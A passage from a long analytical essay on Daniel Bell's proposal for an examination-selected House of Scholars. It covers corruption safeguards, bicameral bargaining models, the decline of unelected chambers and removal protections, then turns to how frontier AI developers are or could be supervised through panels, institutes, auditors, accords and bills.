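The evidence from patent examiners is stronger. Cato Institute research found that they granted more patents to firms that later hired them, and that they extended much of this leniency to other firms nearby. This suggests that they wanted jobs in the area, since merely liking one company would give them no reason to favour its neighbours. If legislators behave the same way, Wang's rule is too narrow, because a member could favour a whole industry and then join a company he had never dealt with.

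Other research on moves between government and business is less discouraging. *Between Boardrooms and the Beltway* (Duchin, Kalmenovitz and Wang, 2024) suggests that senior regulators may regulate more actively to show future employers that they are competent. Emery and Faccio (2025) examined the careers of 420,153 people in top positions at 12,869 firms. They found that firms were more likely to win government contracts after appointing a regulator who had left office within the previous two years, which they attribute to the regulator's knowledge. However, the government was more likely to renegotiate the simpler contracts at extra cost. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *The Good and Bad of the Revolving Door Depend on Context* (2025) reasonably argues that such moves take different forms and have different effects.

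A complete ban on later jobs would also keep some good candidates away. ProMarket's *Closing the Revolving Door Comes With Tradeoffs* (2023) makes this point about regulators. Raymond Fisman and colleagues found that limits on legislators' later lobbying change who runs for office. In a summary for the Cato Institute, they add that politicians who became lobbyists were more likely to have advanced degrees and to come from highly ranked colleges. Such people are likely to do well in an examination, so lobbying firms might want an examined chamber's former members even more than they want former politicians.

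The forfeitable pension may work better against promises of later jobs than against bribes. Bribes are secret, so a $2 million pension with a 10 percent chance of detection deters only bribes of up to $200,000. A job is usually public, so if former members lose the pension for working in an industry they legislated on, an offer must be worth about $2 million before they will consider it. The state would still need to watch for less visible rewards, such as speaking fees or a job for a daughter.

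Someone outside the chamber should enforce the rule. *How firms, bureaucrats, and ministries benefit from the revolving door* (Incerti, 2025) counts Japan's ministries among those who gain when officials move to firms, and an examined chamber might also benefit from having contacts in business.

### Audits and the punishment of relatives

Wang takes his audit from the Republic of Venice. He says that when its rulers left office, auditors checked their finances, and the state penalised their children if money was missing. The evidence for the penalty on children is thin, since Bell heard of it in a conversation with the political scientist Robert Dahl.

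An audit when a member leaves office misses anything the member receives later, so the auditors should return after a few years. Members should also face random audits during their terms. Dahis and colleagues cite a 2018 study of Brazil's audit lottery, which found that an audit made later legal action 20 percent more likely and reduced future corruption by 8 percent. The reduction is modest, but a chamber with 300 members could afford to audit all of them several times.

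Wang is tempted to copy the Venetian penalties on children as well. The visitor objects that the children may be innocent. Wang answers that they rarely are, because the children of Chinese officials often use family connections to make dubious deals. He adds that Chinese tradition treats the family as a single unit, whereas Westerners hold individuals responsible. The visitor recalls that American governments have sometimes done something similar. In 1994, for example, California's voters supported barring the children of illegal immigrants from public schools.

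But if the children are guilty, the state can prosecute them for what they did. A penalty for being someone's child makes a difference only when the child is innocent or can't be proven guilty. The appeal to Chinese tradition doesn't help much either, because Wang himself describes how painful it was when the Communist authorities persecuted his friends for having "bourgeois" relatives. He admits that he is uncomfortable with the idea and that governments could easily abuse it, so he would use it only as a last resort.

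A note in the article credits the philosopher Joseph Chan with a better alternative, in which the state closely monitors the business dealings of officials' children but punishes them only for misdeeds. This addresses Wang's concern about money passing through officials' families without punishing innocent people.

### Signs of corruption and capture

- Years of audits have not led to a single penalty, or only unpopular members receive one.
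- The chamber raises its own pay while cutting the budget of its auditors.
- Members start voting differently in their last year or two.
- Most members who specialise in an industry used to work in it, and their amendments share wording with its trade association's drafts.
- Former members, or their children, soon find work in the industries they legislated on.
- Members who supported the government in close votes become ambassadors or agency heads when they leave.
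- Companies spend more on lobbying the chamber although nobody in it has a campaign to fund.

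## Dividing power with the elected house and settling disputes

Even honest and capable members of a chamber selected by examination will disagree with the elected house, so the constitution has to settle which house prevails. In Bell's dialogue, the American visitor raises this question last, and Professor Wang loses the argument over it.

Besides a delaying power or an absolute veto, a chamber might only be able to publish advice, which the elected house can ignore. The opposite extreme is an override, which lets one house make law over the other's objection, often only with a supermajority such as two-thirds of its members.

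### One bill under different rules

Suppose a law limits building on flood plains, and a scale from 0 to 100 measures how much building it allows. The elected house wants 70 because its voters need homes. The examined chamber wants 40 because it is concerned about floods fifty years from now. Each house prefers whichever option is closer to its own position.

If the present law is at 50 and each house can veto the other's bills, the law stays at 50, because the elected house will accept only a higher number and the chamber only a lower one. If the chamber can only delay bills, the law moves to 70 once the delay runs out. If a majority of the chamber can override the elected house, the law moves to 40.

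Now suppose the present law is at 20, which both houses think too strict. The chamber will accept anything closer to 40 than 20 is, so it will accept up to 60. If the elected house writes the bill and the chamber can only accept or reject it, the elected house proposes 60 and the bill passes. If the chamber writes the bill, it proposes 40, and the elected house agrees because it prefers 40 to 20. The procedural rule about which house writes the bill therefore changes the outcome by 20 points.

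More generally, if the present law is at *q*, below 40, and the elected house makes the proposal, the result is 80 − *q* or 70, whichever is lower. A present law at 30 gives 50, and one at 10 gives 70. The worse the present law is for the chamber, the less its veto limits the elected house, because the chamber can't credibly threaten to keep a law it strongly dislikes.

A power to delay laws is stronger when an election is near. Suppose the elected house passes a law that moves policy from 50 to 70 on some scale, and the chamber can delay it for one year. If the election is five years away, policy spends one year at 50 and four at 70. The average is 66 instead of 70, so the delay is worth 4 points to the chamber. With two years left, the average is 60 and the delay is worth 10 points. In the last year before an election, the delay blocks the law unless the same majority is returned.

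If the present law is at 20, a delay hurts both houses. Waiting a year is as bad for the elected house as settling for 60 at once, and as bad for the chamber as settling for 68 at once. Both houses would do better with any immediate deal between 60 and 68.

So far this section has treated each house as a single person. To see the effect of a supermajority rule, suppose the 600 members of the elected house hold positions spread evenly from 40 to 100, and the 300 members of the chamber hold positions spread evenly from 10 to 70. The middle members still want 70 and 40 respectively. In a note, Bell suggests that a majority of the chamber could override the elected house unless two-thirds of the elected house insisted on its own version. If the elected house passes a bill for 70, the chamber can cut it to 51, because slightly fewer than two-thirds of elected members prefer 70 to 51. If the elected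 house anticipated this, it would pass a bill for 60 instead, because two-thirds of its members want 60 or more and would defend the bill against any cut.

Bell doubts that democrats could accept a rule that takes so much power from the elected house. In this example, though, the elected house gives up only 10 points, and it would give up nothing if all its members wanted 70. It gives up more under Wang's own formula, which lets a supermajority of the scholars override it. Two-thirds of the scholars want 50 or less, so the elected house does best to pass 50, or to leave the law unchanged if it is already at 50.

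Some constitutions send a disputed bill to a joint vote of both houses. The middle position among all 900 members is 60. India has held three joint sittings since independence, and Australia has held only one, in 1974.

| Rule | Result if the present law is at 50 | Result if it is at 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Advice only | 70 | 70 |
| Delaying power of one year | 70, a year later | 70 a year later, or an immediate deal at 60 to 68 |
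| Both houses can veto; elected house proposes | 50 | 60 |
| Both houses can veto; chamber proposes | 50 | 40 |
| Joint vote of both houses | 60 | 60 |
| Chamber can override, but two-thirds of the elected house can insist | 60 | 60 |
| Two-thirds of the chamber can override | 50 | 50 |
| A majority of the chamber can override | 40 | 40 |

The example assumes that everyone knows what everyone else wants. A chamber that wants 40 could pretend to want 30 and refuse anything above 40, and the bluff would work if the elected house believed it. The example also leaves out persuasion, which is the only way advice can work. The chamber's report might convince some elected members that flood plains are more dangerous than they thought, and the elected house would then want 60.

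### Deadlock

When both houses have a veto, any law between 40 and 70 stays unchanged. This protects outdated laws as well as good ones. With an absolute veto, Wang's scholars could have kept the one-child policy for years after the birth rate had collapsed, without persuading any elected member.

A committee with members from both houses, such as Germany's mediation committee, can sometimes break a deadlock by linking questions that the houses would otherwise vote on separately. If the houses consider only flood plains, there is no bill that both prefer to 50. But if the chamber cares most about floods and the elected house cares most about taxes, each can give way on the question that matters less to it.

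Budgets need their own rule, because a government without a budget runs out of money, which is far worse for both houses than any compromise. On the scale, this is like a present law at 0, so the house that writes the budget can expect to get nearly everything it wants. The other house may still refuse if it thinks the elected house will give in first. The British House of Lords rejected the budget in 1909 and lost its veto as a result.

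### Bell's changing answer

Besides the override, Wang at first wants the head of state to come from the House of Scholars, and suggests either its eldest member or the top scorer in the examination. His visitor wants the head of government and the important ministers to come from the elected house. He would let the scholars revise bills, point out flaws, and perhaps supply a ceremonial head of state. He doubts that most Chinese people would accept a body designed to override the leaders they had just chosen. Wang gives in, partly because he needs the democrats' votes at the constitutional convention the next day.

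The visitor consoles Wang by saying that a subordinate chamber could have great moral authority, and that politicians who kept ignoring it might lose their seats. But this fits poorly with Wang's opening argument. If voters punish politicians for ignoring good long-term advice, they are less short-sighted than he thinks, and he has less need of the scholars. A more modest version is plausible, since people who can't judge a flood-plain law themselves can still notice that three hundred well-qualified people object to it. Bell worries in a note, however, that members who leave after seven or eight years might not be able to stand up to elected politicians who have been in parliament for decades.

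Bell's later writing gave the chamber more power. Li describes Bell's book *Beyond Liberal Democracy* (2006) as giving the examined house substantial power to restrict the elected one. In a 2007 *Dissent* article, which China Digital Times quotes, Bell thought China would likely have an examined legislature with "constitutional priority over the democratically elected house." He was partly reporting what people in China had told him in private, so the article is a forecast at least as much as a recommendation.

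By 2015, in *The China Model*, Bell no longer thought the arrangement would work. According to a review by the philosopher Tongdong Bai (2016), *Bai Review Bell, The China Model*, the book considers the House of Lords and the proposals of Sun, Hayek and Jiang. It concludes that the elected house would overshadow the other, because people feel that voting gives them power and would side with the house they had voted for. Bell's evidence is that Japan, South Korea and Taiwan share China's tradition of respect for scholars, but all adopted electoral democracy instead of a mixed system.

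Bell now prefers elections at the local level and selection on merit at the top, with no elected national house. Bell (2017), *Assessing China's Political System*, says that electing the top leaders would wreck the advantages of choosing them for ability and experience. He thinks a referendum could give the system legitimacy for thirty or fifty years. But the Brexit vote made him less confident in referendums, and he suggests that voters might first have to pass a multiple-choice test on the options. Such a test would make the result less convincing to the people whose consent he needs.

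Bai defends his own mixed system, in which elected and merit-selected members share power at the top. He points out that Bell's alternative also depends on a popular vote, which could go against it, especially after a run of failures. Bell hopes that education will help people appreciate rule by merit, and Bai asks why it couldn't also help them appreciate a mixed legislature. He thinks East Asian countries may have chosen electoral democracy because it looked like the only successful system at the time, and it looks less successful now.

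Bai is right that Bell applies a tougher standard to the mixed system than to his own. Japan, South Korea and Taiwan never tried an examined chamber beside an elected house, so their history provides little evidence about whether an elected house would push one aside. But the mixed system faces more frequent threats, because an elected house can challenge an examined chamber over every bill, while the rulers in Bell's system would face a referendum only once every fifty years.

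The chamber may also have less support in tradition than Wang hopes. The Frog in Well blog post *Making China democratic* observes that Sun and the earlier reformer Kang Youwei both wanted a period of tutelage before full democracy, but neither proposed anything like a House of Scholars. The post calls the idea profoundly untraditional.

### What happened to the House of Lords

Bell predicted in 2015 that an unelected house would gradually lose its real influence to the elected one, whatever its constitutional powers. His best evidence is the House of Lords.

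Until 1911 the Lords could veto any bill, although by custom they left taxes to the House of Commons. In 1909 they broke that custom and rejected a budget that taxed land and high incomes. The government fought two elections over the dispute in 1910, and the king agreed to create hundreds of new peers if the Lords would not give way. The Lords then passed the Parliament Act 1911, which let the Commons enact tax and spending bills without the Lords' consent after one month, and most other bills after about two years. In 1949 the Commons used this procedure to cut the two years to one, over the Lords' objections.

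That second step matters for the design of any delaying power, because a chamber doesn't control its own powers if the elected house can use the ordinary procedure to change the length of the delay. The Lords still have an absolute veto over any bill to extend the life of a parliament beyond five years, and an examined chamber could have a similar veto over changes to its own powers. Examinations also protect a chamber better than appointments do against a threat like the king's to create peers, because a government can't fill an examined chamber with its supporters unless it controls the examination.

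The Lords seldom use the power they have left. The Commons passed only seven acts without the Lords' consent between 1911 and 2004. Since 1945 the Lords have also followed a convention of not voting down bills promised in the governing party's manifesto.

The Lords still have some power. Wang admires them as a house that fills in details and closes loopholes, and they defeated the government more than a hundred times in the 2021–22 session. Many of those defeats led to compromises. The political scientist Meg Russell has argued that the Lords became more assertive after 1999, when most hereditary peers left and the remaining members felt more entitled to object. If she is right, a chamber can recover some influence when people think better of how its members got their seats, which is encouraging for a chamber selected by examination.

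The latest reform again changes the membership of the House of Lords but not its powers. Hereditary peers lost their right to sit when the parliamentary session ended on 29 April 2026, according to Full Fact's *Has the government removed hereditary peers from the House of Lords?* (2026). Around 92 had stayed on under a "temporary" compromise from 1999 (Cowan, 2026, *Hereditary peers have left the Lords for the last time*). The Lords resisted to the end, and Telemundo Nebraska's *Lords a-leaving* reports that they won another compromise, under which some hereditary members would return as life peers. Parliament left other questions open, including retirement ages and attendance (Parpworth, 2026, *Calling time on hereditary peers? (Pt 6)*). An unelected house can apparently slow changes to its own membership for decades, even after losing its veto.

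### Taiwan, Bavaria and Ireland

Taiwan's Control Yuan, which investigates officials, once counted as a house of parliament, and provincial and city councils elected its members. Constitutional amendments in 1992 ended its parliamentary status and gave the president the power to nominate its members. From 2005 to 2008 the Control Yuan had no members because opposition legislators refused to vote on the president's nominees. In January 2025 another opposition majority cut most of its operating budget.

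The Examination Yuan has shrunk more quietly. In the 1990s it lost much of its practical control over civil service personnel to the executive, and a 2019 law cut its membership from nineteen to between seven and nine and shortened members' terms from six years to four. Both bodies remain in the constitution, but the legislature has weakened them through nominations, budgets and organising laws.

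An examined chamber would be safer from the first of these methods, because seats would fill automatically after each examination. The elected house could still cut the chamber's budget or interfere through the syllabus. Bell suggests in another note that a committee of the elected house might have the final say on what the examination covers, which would make such interference easier. This might well reassure democrats, as Bell intends, but it would give the elected house some influence over who sits in its weaker rival.

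Bavaria had a Senate until the end of 1999. Trade unions, churches, universities, farmers' groups and other associations chose its sixty members, somewhat as Hong Kong's professions chose theirs. It could comment on bills and object to them, but the state parliament could override an objection by simple majority. In a referendum in February 1998, 69 percent of voters chose to abolish it. Voters can reasonably ask why they should pay for a chamber that can always be overruled.

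Irish voters chose to keep an upper house with little power. The Seanad can delay an ordinary bill for only 90 days, and it has hardly ever done so. Councillors and parliamentarians elect 43 of its 60 members from panels for fields such as agriculture and education, graduates elect six, and the prime minister appoints the other 11. In October 2013 the government asked voters to abolish the Seanad, but nearly 52 percent voted to keep it, on a turnout of 39 percent. Some of them probably distrusted a government that wanted fewer checks on itself.

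Of these four cases, the Seanad's six graduate seats come closest to rewarding education. In 1979 voters approved an amendment allowing parliament to extend the vote for those seats beyond the graduates of two universities. Parliament didn't pass the necessary law until 2024, after the Supreme Court intervened. Elected politicians may therefore neglect a weak house as well as attack it.

Bell reports that Cristopher-Teodor Uglea, one of his commentators, argues that the High Authority, the ancestor of the European Commission, began as a body chosen on merit to lead the European institutions and then lost power to more democratic ones. That is broadly true, but the Commission has kept an almost exclusive right to propose EU laws. The flood-plain example shows how valuable such a right can be. A chamber that expects to lose its veto eventually might do better to ask for a guaranteed right to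 put bills to a vote.

None of these bodies selected its members by open competitive examination, so they test Bell's prediction only indirectly. They do suggest that formal powers alone won't keep a chamber influential.

### Why narrower bodies may last longer

Central banks and constitutional courts are also unelected, and many have kept or gained power since the 1990s. One reason may be that they clash with elected politicians less often than a legislative chamber would. Suppose every serious conflict gives the elected house a 1 percent chance of gathering enough support to strip the unelected body of its power. Over fifty years, a court with one such conflict a year would have about a 61 percent chance of keeping its power (0.99⁵⁰), while a chamber that votes on every bill and has ten conflicts a year would have less than a 1 percent chance (0.99⁵⁰⁰). These numbers are invented, and a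 few big fights matter more than many small ones, but small differences in the rate of conflict add up over time.

Politicians also have their own reasons to protect a narrow body. They can blame a central bank for high interest rates. A party that expects to lose the next election may want a strong court to restrain its successors, which the legal scholar Tom Ginsburg calls political insurance. An examined chamber would restrain successors too, but it would also restrain the current governing party on every subject, so that party would have less reason to protect it.

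A narrow body's work is also easier to judge. Anyone can look up the inflation rate to see how a central bank is doing, but hardly anyone could work out whether a general-purpose chamber had improved five hundred different laws.

A narrow remit does not guarantee independence, however. Turkey's president dismissed three central bank governors in less than two years, from July 2019 to March 2021, and inflation later passed 80 percent. In Taiwan, legislators rejected the president's nominees for the Constitutional Court and raised the number of judges it needed to hear a case, which stopped nearly all its work for most of 2025. People who cite successful central banks and courts as evidence may be overlooking those that governments have already brought under control.

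### Protection against dismissal

American regulators relied for decades on laws that let a president remove them only for cause, such as neglect of duty. On 29 June 2026 the Supreme Court struck down most of this protection in *Trump v. Slaughter*. President Trump had given no cause when, in March 2025, he dismissed Rebecca Slaughter and another member of the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces competition and consumer law (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026).

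The Court ruled for the president by six votes to three and overruled a 1935 precedent that had protected the Commission's members. According to a summary by the law firm DLA Piper (2026), the Court reasoned that because the constitution gives executive power to the president, people who exercise that power for him must answer to him, so he must be able to dismiss them. Democracy Docket's *Shattering decades of precedent, Supreme Court expands Trump’s dismissal powers* quotes Chief Justice John Roberts, who wrote that they can remain accountable to the president, "and the President to the people," only if he has this power. This democratic argument resembles the one Wang's visitor uses against the scholars.

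The Court treated the Federal Reserve differently on the same day, holding by five votes to four in *Trump v. Cook* that Congress may protect the Fed's governors from dismissal without cause, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Cook and For-Cause Removal of Federal Reserve Governors* (2026). Trump had tried to remove Lisa Cook over allegations of mortgage fraud, which she denies, without giving her a proper chance to answer them. The Court didn't define "cause", but Roberts called it a "substantial threshold" because otherwise any alleged misstep could become a pretext for dismissal, according to The Daily Record's *Supreme Court rejects Trump's unprecedented bid to fire Fed's Cook* (2026).

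Cook's position is still uncertain. The Daily Signal's *Supreme Court Cooked Trump’s Efforts to Remove Fed Board Member Lisa Cook* quotes Justice Brett Kavanaugh's separate opinion, in which he writes that the interim ruling does not decide whether the president may ultimately remove her. That will depend largely on facts no court has yet established.

The two rulings complicate the case for narrow remits. The Federal Trade Commission's remit was also narrow, at least compared with a legislature's, yet its members lost their protection. The Fed kept its protection because of its history and the Court's view of what kind of office it is. According to Michigan Public's *Supreme Court cements Trump's power over agencies long considered independent* (2026), Roberts accepted that not every office Congress creates carries executive power, but his examples were federal courts and the Fed. Investors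 would probably also have reacted within hours to a president taking control of interest rates, and few regulators would prompt such a quick reaction if they lost their independence.

Members of an examined chamber would be legislators, so a ruling about executive officials wouldn't apply to them directly. But the chamber would also need examiners to run its examination and auditors to audit its members. In a system like the American one, a president might claim that these examiners and auditors exercise executive power and dismiss them at will. The president could then influence who enters the chamber without removing any sitting member. The constitution should protect the examiners and auditors explicitly, because a court can strike down protection that exists only in an ordinary law.

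### When a formal power has lapsed

The British monarch can in theory still refuse to approve a bill, but the last to do so was Queen Anne in 1708, and nobody drafting a bill today worries about a refusal. An examination-selected chamber's veto could lapse in the same way, and its members might be slow to notice because the wording of the constitution would not have changed.

Disuse alone doesn't prove that a power has lapsed. In the flood-plain example with the present law at 20, the chamber never vetoes anything, but the bill drops from 70 to 60 because the chamber could veto it. The useful evidence is what the elected house does beforehand. If ministers ask what the chamber will accept and change their drafts, the power still has force, but it has probably lapsed if drafts stop changing between the first consultation and the final vote.

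A chamber that votes against bills but always gives way the first time they come back is visibly losing its power. Its members may start to call a veto unthinkable, or something to save for an emergency that never comes. Important bills may also reach the chamber in the last week of a session, or ministers may move their substance into budgets and decrees on which it has no vote.

Changes in funding and staffing give earlier warnings that the chamber is losing power. The elected house may leave posts on the examination board empty, postpone the next examination, or cut the research staff, even while praising the chamber. The president may dismiss an auditor without giving a reason, and the courts may let the dismissal stand while they consider the case, as the Supreme Court did with Slaughter. Lobbyists have little reason to spend money on people who can't affect a law, so if they stop visiting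 the chamber's members, they have probably noticed before anyone else that its vote no longer matters.

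## Expert bodies that supervise AI developers or have been proposed for it

Nobody appears to have published a plan for an examination-selected legislative chamber devoted to AI. But people have proposed many other expert bodies to supervise frontier AI developers (the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI systems), and several already exist. The troubles of the House of Lords and the Federal Trade Commission suggest six questions about each: who picks its members, how anyone checks their expertise, what it can order, who pays for it, who can dismiss its members, and who can overrule it.

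### The EU and the UN

The European Union has given its experts the strongest legal backing. Under the EU's AI Act, the European Commission chooses up to 60 scientists for an advisory panel from applicants, based on their technical record and independence from AI companies. Members serve renewable two-year terms. If the panel suspects that a general-purpose model poses a concrete risk across the EU, it can send a formal alert to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces the rules for such models.

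The panel can't give companies orders, but the Commission, acting through the AI Office, can demand documents, test a model and restrict its sale. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission can also fine the provider up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Companies can challenge these decisions at the EU's Court of Justice.

The AI Office also comes closer than any other body on this list to choosing its staff by examination. The Commission hires its permanent officials through open competitions with tests, but the Office has hired many of its technical specialists on contracts instead.

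One weakness is that the Commission both appoints the scientists and decides whether to act on their alerts. It could ignore an alert to avoid a trade dispute with the United States. The usual reply is that the Commission answers to the elected European Parliament, which can dismiss it. Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that monitors lobbying, objected in 2025 that developers had their own workshops with the people drafting the code of practice for complying with the Act. However, independent academics led the drafting, and Meta disliked the final text and refused to sign it.

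The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 members, proposed by the Secretary-General and appointed by the General Assembly for three years. They publish an annual report on the evidence about AI and may not prescribe policies. The United States voted against the appointments in February 2026 and called the panel an overreach. That seems exaggerated, since the panel can only write reports. The more serious objection is that the governments with the most influence over frontier developers can ignore them.

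### Testing institutes without legal powers

Britain's AI Security Institute and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), employ people who can test frontier models for dangerous capabilities, but neither body can block a model's release. The British institute is part of the government's science and technology department, while CAISI is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a non-regulatory agency within the Commerce Department. Taxpayers fund both, and ministers or department heads can reorganise them.

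The institutes' access to models also depends on the developers. Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy point out in *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* (2026) that companies decide release by release what outsiders may see, and make them sign non-disclosure agreements. An institute that embarrasses a company may therefore see less of that company's next model. In defence of the arrangement, companies may show more to testers who can't punish them, and the institutes could start work without waiting for a statute.

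The US government can already stop a model without any finding from its expert testers, who have no power to stop one themselves. When Anthropic released its Fable 5 model, the Commerce Department imposed export controls that forced the company to disable it, and the White House then put similar pressure on OpenAI. Thomas (2026) reports in *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI* that informal negotiations ended both restrictions. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group, complains in *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* that the administration regularly prevents releases based on unspecified criteria.

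OpenAI's June 2026 blueprint for federal regulation treats CAISI as the expertise to build on, as Thomas notes. It calls for severe-risk evaluations, transparency reports comparable across companies, outside audits, and a "procurement gate" that would make compliance a condition of selling to the government. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) objects that OpenAI presents these as a list of obligations when they are a sequence with unstated prerequisites. For example, an auditor can't certify that a model passed a test until there is an agreed test.

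Nguyen and colleagues write that there is no settled science of assessing frontier models, because models become too capable for the benchmarks and keep changing after they are tested. This criticism applies to nearly every plan in this section. They suggest certifying a company's procedures and its continuous monitoring instead of a single model on a single day, and treating early results as provisional. This is sensible, but a company can follow good procedures and still release a dangerous model.

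### Auditors under state law

American states have moved faster than Congress to regulate AI. A series of state laws requires transparency plans and reports of critical incidents, and Illinois's SB 315 also requires safety audits, according to a summary by the law firm Crowell & Moring, *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026).

California began to regulate AI auditors in autumn 2026, when Governor Gavin Newsom signed two laws. SB 813 sets up a framework for independent verification organisations, private bodies that assess AI systems for safety and risk. AB 1405 creates a state registry of AI auditors and standards for their independence, transparency and integrity. On 18 November Newsom published recommendations that go much further, according to Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026). Under these, the state would set baseline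 standards and require independent testing through training, development and deployment. It could also order an immediate shutdown in an emergency and cap the use of AI systems to design their own successors.

Newsom chose the experts who advised on this report, so they have the standing of an advisory panel. In 2023, one of them, the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield, and Anthropic's Jack Clark proposed "regulatory markets", in which the government sets the goals and licensed private regulators compete to meet them. Newsom leaves office in January 2027, and his successor and the legislature will decide what happens to the report's recommendations, which are not yet law.

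### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies promised four layers of control:

1. internal controls that monitor what models can do, including whether they break into other systems;
2. an internal team to check that the controls work;
3. an independent external auditor;
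4. an independent committee of the board, which receives both sets of reports.

The accord is voluntary. Business Standard's *US AI accord* explains that it names no common auditor or testing method, and that the companies will meet regularly to set the standards. Each company therefore picks and pays its auditor and can replace it. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, sums up the terms as "police yourselves." The heads of Microsoft and AMD attended the meeting but did not sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord*.

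The accord's defenders can say that it took effect at once, while Congress has passed nothing comparable, and the companies have since agreed to deadlines. After a meeting on 3 December, the White House said that they would form the internal team and hire an external auditor by 31 December, and have minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). They will also aim to have their board committees meet by the end of January. The auditors could therefore be hired about a month before the standards are due. This short gap does little harm, but the companies will be writing the standards while paying the auditors who judge them.

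Crowell & Moring note that companies meeting to agree on standards may also raise antitrust concerns, and that plaintiffs have already sued developers for allegedly coordinating to slow development.

On 4 October Trump put Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, in charge of a new Super Intelligence Force. Its three vice chairs run the Federal Trade Commission, the Pentagon's research office and the government's personnel office. The other members include the vice president and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent (Carter, 2026, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*). All of them hold their seats because of their offices, without being tested on their knowledge of AI, and the president can dismiss any of them from the force.

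Clayton has called the government "the cop on the beat", according to MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the 'Cop on the Beat'* (2026), but his task force has so far been closer to a study group. It adopted its charter on 15 October and then had 120 days, until about mid-February 2027, to decide how the government should handle AI. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) describes the first meeting, at which the force commissioned a report from the president's science advisers and discussed no new laws or rules. It may recommend requiring companies to report incidents. In Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'*, Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat, objects that the force lacks a durable strategy backed by Congress. The administration can answer that it moved within weeks, but because the force was created by announcement, a president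 can end it the same way.

### Licensed verifiers

Trahan has a bill of her own, which she introduced on 23 July 2026 with the Republican Jay Obernolte and others. The FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925, would have the Commerce Department license independent verification organisations. A new Under Secretary would oversee them. The bill covers three groups of companies:

- A "very large" developer has earned more than $5 billion and spent at least $10 billion on development over three years. It must hire a licensed verifier of its choice, which reports every six months on whether the company's safety framework is adequate.
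- A "large" developer has earned more than $50 million and spent at least $1 billion over the same period. It needs an auditor only to certify that it follows its own framework, whether or not the framework is any good.
- Every developer of frontier models must publish a report on each new one and report critical safety incidents.

Daniel King, a research fellow at the think tank Foundation for American Innovation, supports the bill but identifies two loopholes. The adequacy review applies only to companies that meet both a spending condition and a revenue condition, so a company that spends far more than $10 billion but has no revenue yet would escape it. (It would apparently escape the compliance audit too.) The bill also defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and the Under Secretary could raise that number but not lower it. If better methods let a company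 reach the same capabilities with less computing, its model would fall outside the law.

The main objection to the bill is that developers choose their own verifiers. King replies that verifiers will compete on reputation and that the department can take away a careless verifier's licence. Losing a licence is a real threat, but the argument from reputation is less convincing. King's examples of what would put off a developer are slowness, incompetence and high prices, and a developer may not mind a verifier that is fast, cheap and lenient.

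To illustrate how much the choice of verifier matters, suppose five verifiers each have an independent 10 percent chance of approving a particular inadequate framework. A developer that can find out beforehand who would approve it has a 41 percent chance of finding at least one (1 − 0.9⁵). If the government assigned the verifier at random, the chance of approval would be 10 percent.

King's account also suggests that a bad report has limited consequences. The Commerce Department could suspend a model's development or deployment only if the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, so a company with an inadequate framework might continue if there were no such risk.

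Saxena (2026) reports in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that Obernolte said in September that he hoped for a hearing in November and that the bill could become part of a larger package for a floor vote in December. The current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and any bill that has not become law by then has to start again. The next Congress has 250 Democrats in the House and 56 in the Senate. In *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, Wiblin thinks that a strong AI bill might well get the 60 Senate votes it needs to avoid a filibuster, but that the president could veto it. Even if every Democrat voted to override the veto, 40 Republican representatives and 11 Republican senators would have to join them. Wiblin sees more hope in adding money for CAISI to a spending bill that a president can hardly refuse.

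In an older proposal, *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025), the policy analyst Dean Ball suggests that the government license private overseers and let developers opt in. Developers certified by an overseer would get protection from lawsuits over harm customers do with their models. That protection would probably attract companies, but people harmed by a certified model could lose their claim against its developer, and the overseers would be selling something very valuable to the firms they inspect. Ball relies on the government to supervise the overseers.

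ARI takes the opposite position on liability, so passing an inspection would never protect a developer from a lawsuit. Its blueprint would have a federal regulator set minimum standards for five kinds of risk, from chemical and biological weapons to loss of control. The plan covers any developer that trains a model with at least 10²⁶ operations and has spent at least $100 million on training in the past year. Government examiners would do all the inspections at first, because no healthy market for private verifiers exists. If one develops, private verifiers would take over some of the work in stages. In the second stage, the government and a verifier chosen by the developer would both inspect each kind of risk. In the last stage, the developer would pick one verifier and the government would assign another.

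With the five verifiers in the example above, the chance that both approve the inadequate framework is then about 2 percent. This assumes that the verifiers make their mistakes independently. If they all use the same flawed test, a second verifier does not lower the chance of approval.

Even then, the government would keep inspecting a share of the companies itself, and it alone would judge whether a framework is adequate. ARI would also let senior officials halt dangerous development or recall a model. Such an order would lapse after 72 hours unless the government asked a court to extend it, and the court would need substantial evidence of present or imminent severe harm to do so. The system would expire after nine years unless Congress renewed it.

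Thomas's argument about pay is probably the best one against ARI's plan. Good AI engineers cost roughly $1 million a year, and Congress does not write laws that let civil servants earn that much. ARI suggests borrowing a national laboratory's special hiring and pay rules, which would help, though perhaps not enough to match what developers pay. The rule that standards may never fall could also preserve a mistaken requirement. ARI says regulators could relax technical details as safety science improves, as long as the margin of safety does not shrink, but that would require measuring the margin, which nobody can yet do reliably.

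### A FINRA for AI

Thomas would address the pay problem by putting the experts in a private body. In April 2026, Thomas proposed an AI body similar to the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which oversees American securities brokers under the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). FINRA is a self-regulatory organisation, meaning that the industry pays for it and helps write rules that the government supervises. Google adopted Thomas's idea in June.

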